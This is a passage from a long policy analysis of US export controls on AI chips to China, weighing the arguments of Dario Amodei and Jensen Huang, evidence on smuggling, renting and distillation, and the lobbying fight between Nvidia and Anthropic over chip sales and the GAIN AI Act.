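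Another possibility is that the controls began too late. Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s until late 2023 and foreign HBM until the end of 2024. If so, the gap should widen as those chips age and the HBM runs out, and developers without newer chips should fall behind first. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is a strong model trained on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still show traces of Hopper chips, but the method cannot distinguish an H800 from a smuggled H100 or a licensed H200. The gap shows little sign of widening so far. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a difference too small to mean much.

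If **smuggling and renting** keep the gap small, the best new Chinese models should show signs of restricted chips, and the weights study found such signs in six models from four companies. This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations. It does not show whether the chips were smuggled or rented, which matters because the remote access rule addresses only renting, or how much the Blackwells contributed. If Alibaba's next models keep pace on Hopper chips alone, access to Blackwells was probably not decisive.

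**Copying** could also keep the gap small. In "distillation", a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves much of the effort of finding out what works. A developer that relies on distillation should follow the leaders closely but never overtake them, and do worse on tasks unlike those it copied. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complained about distillation by Chinese companies, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. An American official said that DeepSeek's latest training probably relied on it (Particle.news' *U.S. Says DeepSeek Trained New AI on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips*). All of these accusers have an interest in the matter. The somewhat larger lag on cyber tasks is consistent with distillation, but it could just as well come from differences in how the two organizations measure.

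Chinese developers have also found more efficient methods. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training of DeepSeek-V3 cost only about $5.6 million. In testimony to Congress, Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. More efficient methods help a company with more chips at least as much, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so efficiency alone does not remove the advantage of an American lead in hardware.

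Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Old stock and rented or smuggled chips supply enough computing power for a few large training runs, while efficient methods and copying help developers achieve more with each run. The evidence isn't good enough to say how much each one contributes.

If this account is right, the controls should have their largest effect on activities that need many chips at once, such as serving millions of users and running many experiments in parallel. The waiting list for Kimi K3, DeepSeek's warning about V4 and Lin's complaint about research all fit this. So does Epoch AI's finding that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. But Chinese companies also charge less, and their customers at home are less used to paying for software, so a chip shortage can explain only part of the difference in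 revenue.

The controls have also pushed customers toward Chinese chip makers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* calls the controls a catalyst for the domestic industry. Huawei's orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent support this, although Beijing wanted such an industry long before 2022 and has kept out American chips to protect it. So far, output has not kept up with the extra demand. The price of Huawei's 950PR chips rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released V4, because Huawei could not make enough of them.

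## The arguments for and against selling, premise by premise

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has made one of the fullest public cases for withholding advanced chips from China. The fullest case for selling them comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants Chinese customers. Their facts should be checked for that reason, but a financial interest doesn't make either argument wrong.

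The two men disagree less than the headlines suggest, since neither wants to sell China everything. Huang told House committees on 1 December 2026 that "National security must set the boundaries", according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. Two days later he told senators that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The dispute is mostly about chips like the H200, which are behind the American frontier but ahead of anything made in China.

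### The case for denial

1. Computing power limits what AI a country can build and run.
2. China cannot soon replace the chips that the United States withholds.
3. A lead in AI matters for military and political security.
4. The security gained is worth more than the sales, goodwill and influence lost.

If all four are true, the United States should withhold the chips.

### Computing power as the limit

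Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025, bases the first premise on scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training. As an illustration, he supposes that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. On that curve, a developer with a seventh of its rival's budget would solve about 17 points fewer:

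$$20 \times \log_{10} 7 \approx 17$$

Amodei was writing just after DeepSeek released strong, cheaply trained models, which many people took as proof that chips mattered less than previously thought. He replied that, by his guess, the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. He argued that American developers would adopt the same methods and spend the savings on better models.

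His numbers also show how little time a hardware advantage might buy. If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer with a seventh of the computing power can reach today's best result in

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 4} \approx 1.4 \text{ years}$$

from efficiency alone. By then the leader should have moved on. So even on Amodei's own assumptions, denial delays each new capability in China by a year or two and doesn't prevent it.

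Huang puts more weight on people. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, he argued that most advances in AI had come from better algorithms, and that China has half the world's AI researchers. Patel answered that this makes chips more important, because computing power is what limits those researchers, as several of them have complained. Patel's argument is stronger. DeepSeek is also a poor example of a developer managing without chips. Amodei cites reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had.

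### What China can replace

The second premise looks strong for now, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huang told Patel that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because it has plenty of electricity and empty, fully powered data centers. Cheap power does make an inefficient chip worth running, but Huawei would need about 46 million of its 950-series chips to match Nvidia's 2026 output, and it is making about 1.5 million chips of all kinds. Asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang said "millions", but Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025.

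The most doubtful part of the premise is "soon". Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If he was right about the timing, Chinese factories cannot catch up before then. If such systems arrive in the late 2030s, a few years of chip shortages in China now may have little effect beyond Nvidia's sales. People who expect slow progress in AI therefore have less reason to support denying China chips, even if they share Amodei's view of its government.

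His threshold is also ambiguous. China already has roughly two million H100-equivalents, which could generously be called "millions of chips", but they are spread across many companies and no single developer has close to that number.

### What a lead is worth

Amodei thinks that if China gets millions of chips, both it and the United States will have extremely capable AI, and China might turn more of its talent and money to military uses. Combined with its industrial base, that could give it "a commanding lead on the global stage". If China doesn't get the chips, he expects only the United States and its allies to have such systems, at least for a while. He thinks they might then make their lead last, because AI can help build better AI.

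A weaker version of the premise requires only a lead of some months. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because, the company reported, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Patel pointed out that American companies had time to repair their software because an American developer got this capability first. He added that the number of copies an attacker can run also matters, since a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

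Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" of a kind abundant in China. He thought the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for. Talks might help, but they don't conflict with being first. Huang conceded that it would be bad if Chinese companies found the flaws in American software before American ones did.

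A more awkward objection is that denial should hurt Chinese start-ups, hospitals and students well before it hurts Chinese weapons designers, because a government short of chips can give its army priority. Amodei writes that the goal is to prevent military dominance and that everyone should benefit from AI, but it is hard to see how controls on chips for a whole country could deny it military dominance without also denying its people those benefits. Anthropic also does not sell its own models to Chinese-owned companies. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice more harshly, as one between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by Chinese. Someone who fears any country having a commanding lead will accept that the lead matters and still not want the United States to have it.

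### Gains and costs

The fourth premise compares things that nobody has measured on a common scale. Much of the downside of controls depends on how China responds. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals to the United States. The remote access rule put that bargain at risk, although American officials were already complaining that too few rare earth magnets were arriving.

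Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the newspaper that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except possibly Taiwan. This is evidence that the controls seriously damage relations with China, and also that they hurt China, because Beijing would have little reason to be so upset about losing chips it could easily replace.

Share prices the day after the rule came out were consistent with both sides' arguments. The Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while the chip manufacturer SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI now and help Chinese chips later, but one day's trading is weak evidence of which effect will be larger.

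### The case for selling

1. Chinese companies will get enough computing power whatever the United States does.
2. If they get it from Nvidia, they and the users of their models will stay on Nvidia's software.
3. Lost sales leave American companies with less money for research.
4. Without competition from Nvidia, Huawei has a protected home market from which it can expand abroad.

If these are true, the United States should sell China good chips and keep the best for itself.

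The Trump administration has used parts of this argument. When the government agreed to license the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it wanted Chinese developers to get addicted to American technology. Trump promised jobs and money for taxpayers when he announced the H200 policy that December, and BIS cited American leadership in AI. The administration has not published an analysis of how the sales would produce that leadership.

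### Whether China gets the computing power anyway

Patel noticed a tension between Huang's claim that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete, because its chips are better, and his claim that China would do much the same things without those chips. Huang answered, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

That is consistent as far as it goes, but it leaves out how much of the other choice is available. Suppose that Nvidia sells China $N$ H200s, and that for each one, Chinese companies use $d$ fewer H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips. China's computing power then grows by

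$$N(1 - d)$$

If $d$ is 1, each H200 only replaces Huawei chips, so refusing to sell achieves nothing and gives Huawei the revenue. If $d$ is 0, every H200 is a net gain for China and Huawei loses nothing.

In 2026 $d$ was probably close to zero. Huawei could not make enough chips for its customers and raised its prices, so a company that got H200s left more Ascends for someone else. $d$ should rise as Chinese memory production grows, so the argument for selling may be stronger in 2030 than it is now.

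Huang also argues that China has already passed the threshold of computing power at which its AI becomes dangerous. Patel answered that there is no threshold, because any extra computing power helps. Huang is right that there is a threshold for training one strong model, and several Chinese developers evidently have enough chips to do it. But extra chips still help, as Patel says, because developers can use them to run more copies of the model and test more new ideas.

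Renting and smuggling make the premise more plausible. The Institute for Progress expected about a third of China's computing power to come from renting by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times. On that forecast, perfect enforcement would remove about 40% of the total, which is a large share but less than half. Huang told the House committees that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, according to a lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Opponents of the controls can cite this as proof that they are being evaded, and supporters can cite it as a reason to enforce them better.

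### Whether sales create dependence

Nvidia's chips run programs written for CUDA, its software platform. A company that has spent years writing for CUDA has to rewrite and retune its programs before they run well on a Huawei chip. Huang argues that software compatibility also affects which chips other countries buy. Chinese developers publish many of the most popular open models, and a buyer in India or Africa will want whichever hardware runs those models best, whether it is Nvidia's or Huawei's.

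Patel objected that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so switching is evidently possible. He added that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold very well in China but did not stop Chinese rivals from taking over. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, and gave the x86 and ARM processor families as examples. The x86 example supports him, since most personal computers have used x86 for over forty years. But Anthropic could switch because it had the money and the engineers, which Alibaba and ByteDance also have. Lock-in should be strongest for small companies and universities, which matter least to the military balance.

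The word "dependence" also covers two benefits. The commercial benefit is that customers keep buying out of habit and American companies set the standards. The political benefit is leverage over China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to drug dealing, in which Nvidia gets China hooked "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". This leverage is doubtful, because a chip keeps working for years after the seller cuts off the supply. Washington can only threaten future purchases, and each time it carries out the threat, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, Chinese customers get another reason to find a different supplier.

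Amodei rejected the idea in January 2026, writing that China is determined to build its own chip industry either way and that "all we are doing by selling them chips is giving them a big boost" in the years this takes. Beijing's behavior mostly supports him. It lets in a limited number of H200s for training and steers companies to domestic chips for running models, which fills the gap in China's own production without taking much business from Huawei. Under the proposal to make companies buy Chinese chips in a fixed ratio to H200s, American sales would even have increased Huawei's business.

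On the other hand, Beijing would hardly need to ration H200s if they posed no threat to Chinese suppliers. Its caution suggests that unrestricted sales would keep many Chinese companies on Nvidia's software, much as Huang claims. But Washington can't ensure unrestricted sales on its own, because Beijing can accept only the chips that suit its plans.

DeepSeek's V4 model shows how mixed the results are. In the April interview, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei first. V4 came out that same month and ran on Huawei's Ascend chips from the start, but the traces of Blackwell chips in its parameters suggest that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for training.

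### Whether a chip two generations old helps much

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Nvidia has released two newer generations since. It has 29% of the total processing performance (TPP) and 60% of the memory bandwidth of the B300, a chip from the first of those newer generations, which is why it is out of date for an American buyer. A Chinese buyer would compare it with Huawei's 950DT, which has half the H200's TPP and five sixths of its memory bandwidth.

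To match the TPP of 10,000 B300s, a Chinese company would need about 34,000 H200s or 67,500 950DTs. At the prices assumed earlier, the H200s would cost about $1 billion and the B300s $400 million. The H200s would also draw perhaps 10 megawatts more, which at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $7 million a year. Using older chips therefore makes a large cluster more expensive, mainly because the company has to buy more of them, but a company the size of Alibaba could still afford frontier training.

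Huang told Patel that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper chips. He meant that China can manage with its own chips, which he considers about as good as Hopper. But the H200 is a Hopper chip, and if Hopper is good enough to train the leading models, the H200's age is no reason to think that selling it is safe.

The number of chips sold matters more than their age. If each of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China matched the H200, they would have about as much computing power in total as everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Nvidia's shipments to China in its best quarter probably came to about a tenth of that. The same policy could have been nearly harmless or very generous, depending on how many chips Beijing let in.

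### Revenue and research

In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. He expected that market to be worth $50 billion in 2026 and thought it would be a shame to lose the jobs and tax revenue, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He also complained that Nvidia's write-off of H20 chips was as big as many semiconductor companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025).

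Selling to China would bring Nvidia substantial revenue, but the link between that revenue and its research is weak. Nvidia's data-center business takes in about $430 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, and even the whole $50 billion would have added only 12% to that. Its research spending rose from about $7 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $13 billion in fiscal 2025, while the controls were tightening. When TSMC can't make enough chips for everyone, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell in China usually goes to another customer, so Nvidia doesn't lose much of the revenue. The H20 was an exception because nobody else wanted it.

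The premise holds up better for the companies that make chipmaking equipment, some of which have earned more than a third of their revenue in China and have no equivalent of the AI chip boom to replace it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless told senators in June 2026 that the controls on that equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to The Korea Times. It is consistent to support selling China chips while withholding the tools for making them, and this is probably the most defensible version of the case for selling. The tool controls would keep Huawei behind, so Chinese customers would continue to want Nvidia's chips.

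### Huawei's protected market

Huang compares AI with 5G mobile networks. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he told the House committees, according to IBTimes UK. He argues that restrictions on American suppliers give Huawei a home market to itself, where it can improve its products and set its own standards before competing abroad.

Huawei used a large home market to become a cheap and competent exporter of network equipment, which supports Huang's worry about a protected market. But the example is weak evidence about the effects of export controls, because they did not cause the American decline in that industry. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011, long before the US put Huawei on the Entity List.

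Beijing can also protect that market itself, as it did with the H20 and the H200, so lifting the controls would not remove the protection. In the short run, more customers don't help Huawei much, because it can't get enough memory to supply its existing customers. The argument is stronger over ten years, because guaranteed demand makes it safer for investors to pay for new factories, and Chinese engineers learn by fixing problems that they could otherwise avoid by buying Nvidia's chips.

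Patel doubted that Huawei's chips could compete abroad with American ones made on much more advanced processes. Huang replied that chip architecture, networking and software matter more than the manufacturing process. In a January 2025 article quoted in Amodei's essay, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security advisor, found no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. Such clusters would be one of the first signs that Huang is right.

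### What would count against each premise

| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Computing power limits a country's AI | A developer with a tenth of its rivals' chips, including rented ones, builds the best model and serves it to as many users |
| China cannot soon replace the chips | Huawei reaches a quarter of Nvidia's yearly computing output without foreign memory |
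| A lead matters for security | Rivals repeatedly gain dangerous capabilities before the leader's country has used its head start to prepare |
| The gain exceeds the cost | Chinese models keep pace while China's countermeasures do lasting damage to American industry |
| China gets the computing power anyway | Chinese developers delay models and turn away users once the remote access rule takes hold |
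| Sales keep China on Nvidia's software | Companies with plenty of H200s move to Chinese chips as fast as companies without them |
| Lost sales weaken research | Nvidia's research spending keeps growing without China |
| Denial builds up Huawei | Huawei's output depends on its memory supply and stays the same however many Nvidia chips Beijing admits |

Some of these observations will be hard to make. Companies seldom publish which chips they use, and if a head start prevents an attack, there is no attack to observe.

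### The race as the danger

At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said in his statement that day that America must win. A third group of critics thinks the real problem is the assumption they share. If advanced AI could escape its makers' control, these critics argue, a race is dangerous because it gives every developer a reason to skip safety work, and the winner may be whoever skipped the most.

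Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Teams take more risks when a little extra speed could decide who wins, and when they are more afraid of a rival winning.

Chip controls affect AI safety in two opposing ways. A longer lead gives the leader time to be careful, as Anthropic was with Mythos. But the controls also increase hostility, and Chinese developers who feel cornered may take less care in order to catch up. Huang makes a related point when he warns against "victimizing" China and turning it into an enemy, although the conclusion he draws serves Nvidia's interests.

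The benefit depends on whether the leader can use the extra time. The leading American developers are often only weeks or a few months apart, so a company that pauses for safety loses ground to its American rivals long before a Chinese company catches up. Denying chips to China can't fix that. Without some agreement or regulation at home, the lead over China mostly gives American companies more time to race each other. That weakens the safety argument for controls, but it isn't an argument for selling, which would add more well-equipped competitors to the race.

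### Controls as a basis for an agreement

Some people who want to slow AI down see chip controls as a first step toward a treaty. Countries that agreed to limit large training runs would need to check that nobody was cheating. A training run leaves little trace outside the data center, but the chips are easier to track because only a few factories can make them and a frontier model needs thousands of them in one place. An inspector who knows where the chips are can concentrate on a small number of sites.

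BIS already has some of what this would need: a standard measure of computing power (TPP), monthly reports on shipments to certain countries, and rules that make foundries check what they are making. The Chip Security Act would add location checks. The United States could also offer chips in exchange for China's participation, but only if it hasn't already sold them.

BIS designed these tools to keep America ahead, so Beijing has little reason to accept them as neutral. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted in November that the two governments were expected to hold their first dialogue on AI safety just as the remote access rule came out, and that the dispute might affect the talks.

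Denying China chips may also make a future treaty harder to verify. An Nvidia chip in Shanghai can have a known serial number and a way of proving its location, but American inspectors would have neither for an Ascend chip that SMIC made in China. If the controls lead China to build its own supply chain, verification would have to rely on Chinese records or on inspections inside Chinese factories.

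Patel compared chips to enriched uranium, which he said Americans would not want to send abroad, but countries routinely export low-enriched uranium for power stations under international inspection. A similar policy for chips, which neither Huang nor Amodei proposes, would let China buy good ones if it accepted checks on how it used them. Beijing rejected much milder measures when it accused Nvidia of building tracking into the H20, so it would probably agree only if American data centers faced the same checks.

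### The cost to third countries

When American politicians weigh the benefits of controls against the harms, they usually mean the harms to Americans. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil had no say in the remote access rule, but their data centers have to investigate their customers for a foreign agency and may lose the Chinese ones.

The rule also favors American companies. A Malaysian cloud provider now needs a license for advanced chips, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia needs only to have its shipments reported. BIS has a security reason for this, because it can punish a company in California more easily than one in Johor. But the rule has the same commercial effect as one designed to protect American cloud companies.

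Many of these data centers exist because the earlier controls drove Chinese customers abroad. Part of the loss is therefore business that export controls created, which makes losing it less unfair. This argument is weaker for an operator who borrowed money when such rentals seemed legal. It is weaker still for Israeli chip designers, who had no part in the rental trade but face a new license requirement.

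### China's charge of coercion

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the remote access rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" on 17 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also said the rule undermined market rules. Both outlets are state-run and reliable for what the government said.

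"Long-arm jurisdiction" fairly describes a rule under which a Japanese company may need US permission to rent Taiwanese-made chips to a Chinese customer. China claimed similar powers in October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the requirement after the Busan summit. China therefore seems to object more to being the target of such rules than to the rules themselves.

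Coercion normally means threatening someone in order to change what they do. Most of the chip controls don't fit that definition, because Washington has not offered to lift them if China changes some policy. The charge of coercion fits better where the United States has bargained with controls, as when it allowed H20 sales again during talks over rare earth magnets or suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for minerals.

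Those bargains also support the complaint about national security. If an H200 in Shenzhen is a military danger, a 25% payment to the US Treasury doesn't make it safer. When a government trades security restrictions for money and magnets, others can more easily believe that the restrictions were about commerce all along.

Chinese commentators weaken their own case when they argue that the controls don't work. Experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* predicted that the rule would not stop the steady development of Chinese AI and might hurt American sales. If they are right about Chinese AI, China has suffered much less harm than its diplomats claim.

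## The conflict between chip makers and AI developers

Nvidia and Anthropic have argued in public over chip sales to China since the spring of 2025, while doing more and more business with each other. Other large companies are harder to assign to one side, because several of them both design chips and train models. In Congress, Nvidia defeated one bill in 2025 and was close to losing the fight over another a year later. By then, its chief executive's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had made the company's conduct a political issue.

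### Lobsters and tall tales

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic endorsed it and asked for stricter terms. The company wanted a lower threshold for exports to middle-tier countries, tighter measures against smuggling and more money for enforcement, according to Thubron, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like*. As evidence of smuggling, Anthropic cited two people whom Hong Kong customs officers had arrested in 2023 with 70 graphics cards and 617 pounds of lobsters, and a woman who had tried to enter China with 202 Intel processors under a fake pregnant belly.

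Nvidia answered that American firms should concentrate on innovation and not "tell tall tales" about heavy, delicate electronics hidden in baby bumps or among live lobsters. (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says US 'Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea'* has Anthropic accusing Nvidia of telling tales, which is the wrong way round.)

Anthropic's examples were weak because Intel's processors were not AI chips and 70 graphics cards would not train much. But Alan Hao Hsu's guilty plea and the Supermicro indictment later suggested that large-scale smuggling was going on at the time. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

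The quarrel became personal in June 2025, after Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said Amodei believed AI was "so scary that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should do it, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. The next month, Amodei said on a podcast that he had never claimed only Anthropic should build AI, and called the accusation an outrageous lie.

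Huang thinks companies that call for restrictions want to keep others out of the market. The phrase "only they" overstates the effect of the chip controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors but not OpenAI or Google, its strongest rivals. Huang later said that no company should ask governments for more AI regulation, and that those who did had "deeply conflicted" intentions. Nvidia has also lobbied governments about AI, though usually for looser rules.

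### What Amodei said at Davos

Five days after the H200 policy took effect in January 2026, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief asked Amodei about it on stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei called the policy crazy and said it was "a bit like, I don't know, like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and bragging that Boeing had made the case, presumably meaning the bomb's casing.

Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* says the CEO likened Nvidia, his company's business partner, to an arms supplier. According to IBTimes UK, he added that he was talking about the policy and not about particular people, a qualification that headlines left out. The comparison rests on his view that the chips will soon make possible what he described as tens of millions of minds, each smarter than any Nobel laureate, under one country's control. Someone who doesn't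 expect that soon has much less reason to compare an H200 chip to a weapon.

Nvidia welcomed the H200 policy as a "thoughtful balance" and said that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors on US entity lists. The main such competitor in this market is Huawei.

The argument spread to open models in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot published the parameters of its Kimi K3. Supporters of open models blamed Anthropic for pushing the Trump administration to restrict them, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026). On 27 July Amodei denied having lobbied for a ban, Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*. He said his objection was to selling chips to China. Anthropic and Nvidia also have different interests in open models.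 A free model nearly as good as Anthropic's takes customers from Anthropic, but everyone who downloads it needs hardware to run it, which Nvidia wants to supply.

Neither Huang nor Amodei had changed his position by December. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Huang still defended licensed sales and that Amodei opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

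### Customer, supplier and investor

Two months before Davos, Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and work with it to make their products run better together. In the same deal, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing from Microsoft. Some of Nvidia's investment should therefore come back to it as sales.

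Anthropic and Nvidia both had reasons to keep working together while they argued. Anthropic needs more computing power than it can easily get, and Nvidia wants the business of a developer that also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips. Amodei's criticism of a supplier and investor is some evidence that he means what he says, though Nvidia was unlikely to punish such a large customer for it. He said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is his own figure, but it suggests his position on China has cost Anthropic some money.

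### What each side stands to gain

Some analysts thought Nvidia could earn as much as $30 billion a year from the H200 policy, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*. At $30,000 a chip, that would require selling a million H200s a year, more than BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together by May 2026. Even in its best quarter, Nvidia's licensed sales ran at an annual rate of less than $10 billion.

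AMD had less money at stake but probably a larger share of its business. It warned investors in April 2025 that the restrictions on its MI308 chip could cost it up to about $800 million. BIS later approved at least 225,000 AMD chips for Tencent, ByteDance and Didi. Even at a guessed price of $15,000 each, they would bring in about $3.4 billion, roughly a fifth of what AMD's data-center business earned in 2025.

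American AI developers could gain in two ways when Chinese companies lose access to chips, by getting the chips themselves and by facing weaker competition. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* emphasizes the chips. It points out that American companies have trouble building data centers at home and could take over capacity in Malaysia that the remote access rule closes to Chinese renters. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that such rentals supply 24% of China's AI computing power. If the roughly two million H100-equivalents inside China make up the other 76%, the rented capacity is about

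$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{0.24}{0.76} \approx 630{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

That is less than 3% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The 80,000 or so H200s that Nvidia sold to China in its best quarter are an even smaller share. The extra chips would help a company that needs a data center this month, but they would do little to relieve the shortage.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably gain more from weaker Chinese competition than from avoiding delays to their chip orders. Some of the customers on Moonshot's waiting list for Kimi K3 presumably went to an American company. A developer with few chips also runs fewer experiments, so its next model is likely to be worse. Both effects would benefit Anthropic and OpenAI even if no Chinese chip order ever delayed one of theirs.

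### Companies that fit neither camp

Google and Amazon each design AI chips, train models, rent out computing power and own part of Anthropic. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a very large number of AMD chips and received the right to acquire about a tenth of AMD's shares if both companies met certain targets. OpenAI's potential stake would therefore be worth less if AMD lost sales in China.

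These companies' positions follow what they buy and sell more closely than what kind of company they are. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas, but in November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that it publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. The two positions are consistent, because a cloud company can want chips to flow freely to its own sites abroad but not to Alibaba's. Officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they also supported the bill. Anthropic was in favor too, while Google and Meta had taken no position.

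In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, OpenAI supported keeping the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, with China shut out and more countries in the top tier. But that August its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he doubted export controls would work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways around them.

In its comments on the same plan, Google complained that the AI Diffusion Rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. Google also has reason to be cautious because it has begun offering its own AI chips to outside customers and could one day want to sell them more widely. Meta trains models and buys large numbers of chips, so it would have benefited from priority over Chinese buyers. But it also reported $18.4 billion of revenue from China in 2024, about 11% of its total, mostly from Chinese companies advertising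 to customers abroad. Fear of retaliation against that business could explain its silence on the bill, although Meta has not said so.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked senators in May 2025 to balance security with wide adoption of American technology, and warned that other suppliers would step in where American companies could not sell. Huang has made the same argument in stronger language. AMD has avoided a public fight with any AI developer, and hopes to win several of them as customers from Nvidia.

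| Company | AI chips | AI models | Position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells them | Some open models | For licensed sales |
| AMD | Sells them | Some open models | For licensed sales |
| Google | Designs, rents out and sells them | Among the leaders | None on the GAIN AI Act, November 2025 |
| Amazon | Designs and rents them out | Its own, and a stake in Anthropic | Reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act in private, November 2025 |
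| Microsoft | Designs some and buys many | Its own, and stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Backed the GAIN AI Act, November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Buys them, with an option on AMD shares | Among the leaders | Keep China shut out (March 2025), doubts that controls work (August 2025) |
| Meta | Designs some and buys many | Its own | None on the GAIN AI Act, November 2025 |
| Anthropic | Buys and rents them | Among the leaders | Against |

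### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Before selling advanced chips to China or another arms-embargoed country, a company would have had to certify that American customers had had the chance to buy them and that no American orders were waiting.

Nvidia argued that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, because the company never made American customers wait in order to serve foreign ones. In early December 2025, Huang met President Trump and several senators, and told reporters that the bill would be "detrimental" to the United States. Negotiators left the measure out of the final defense bill. Trump announced the approval of H200 sales within days, though The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*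 says it came "weeks later".

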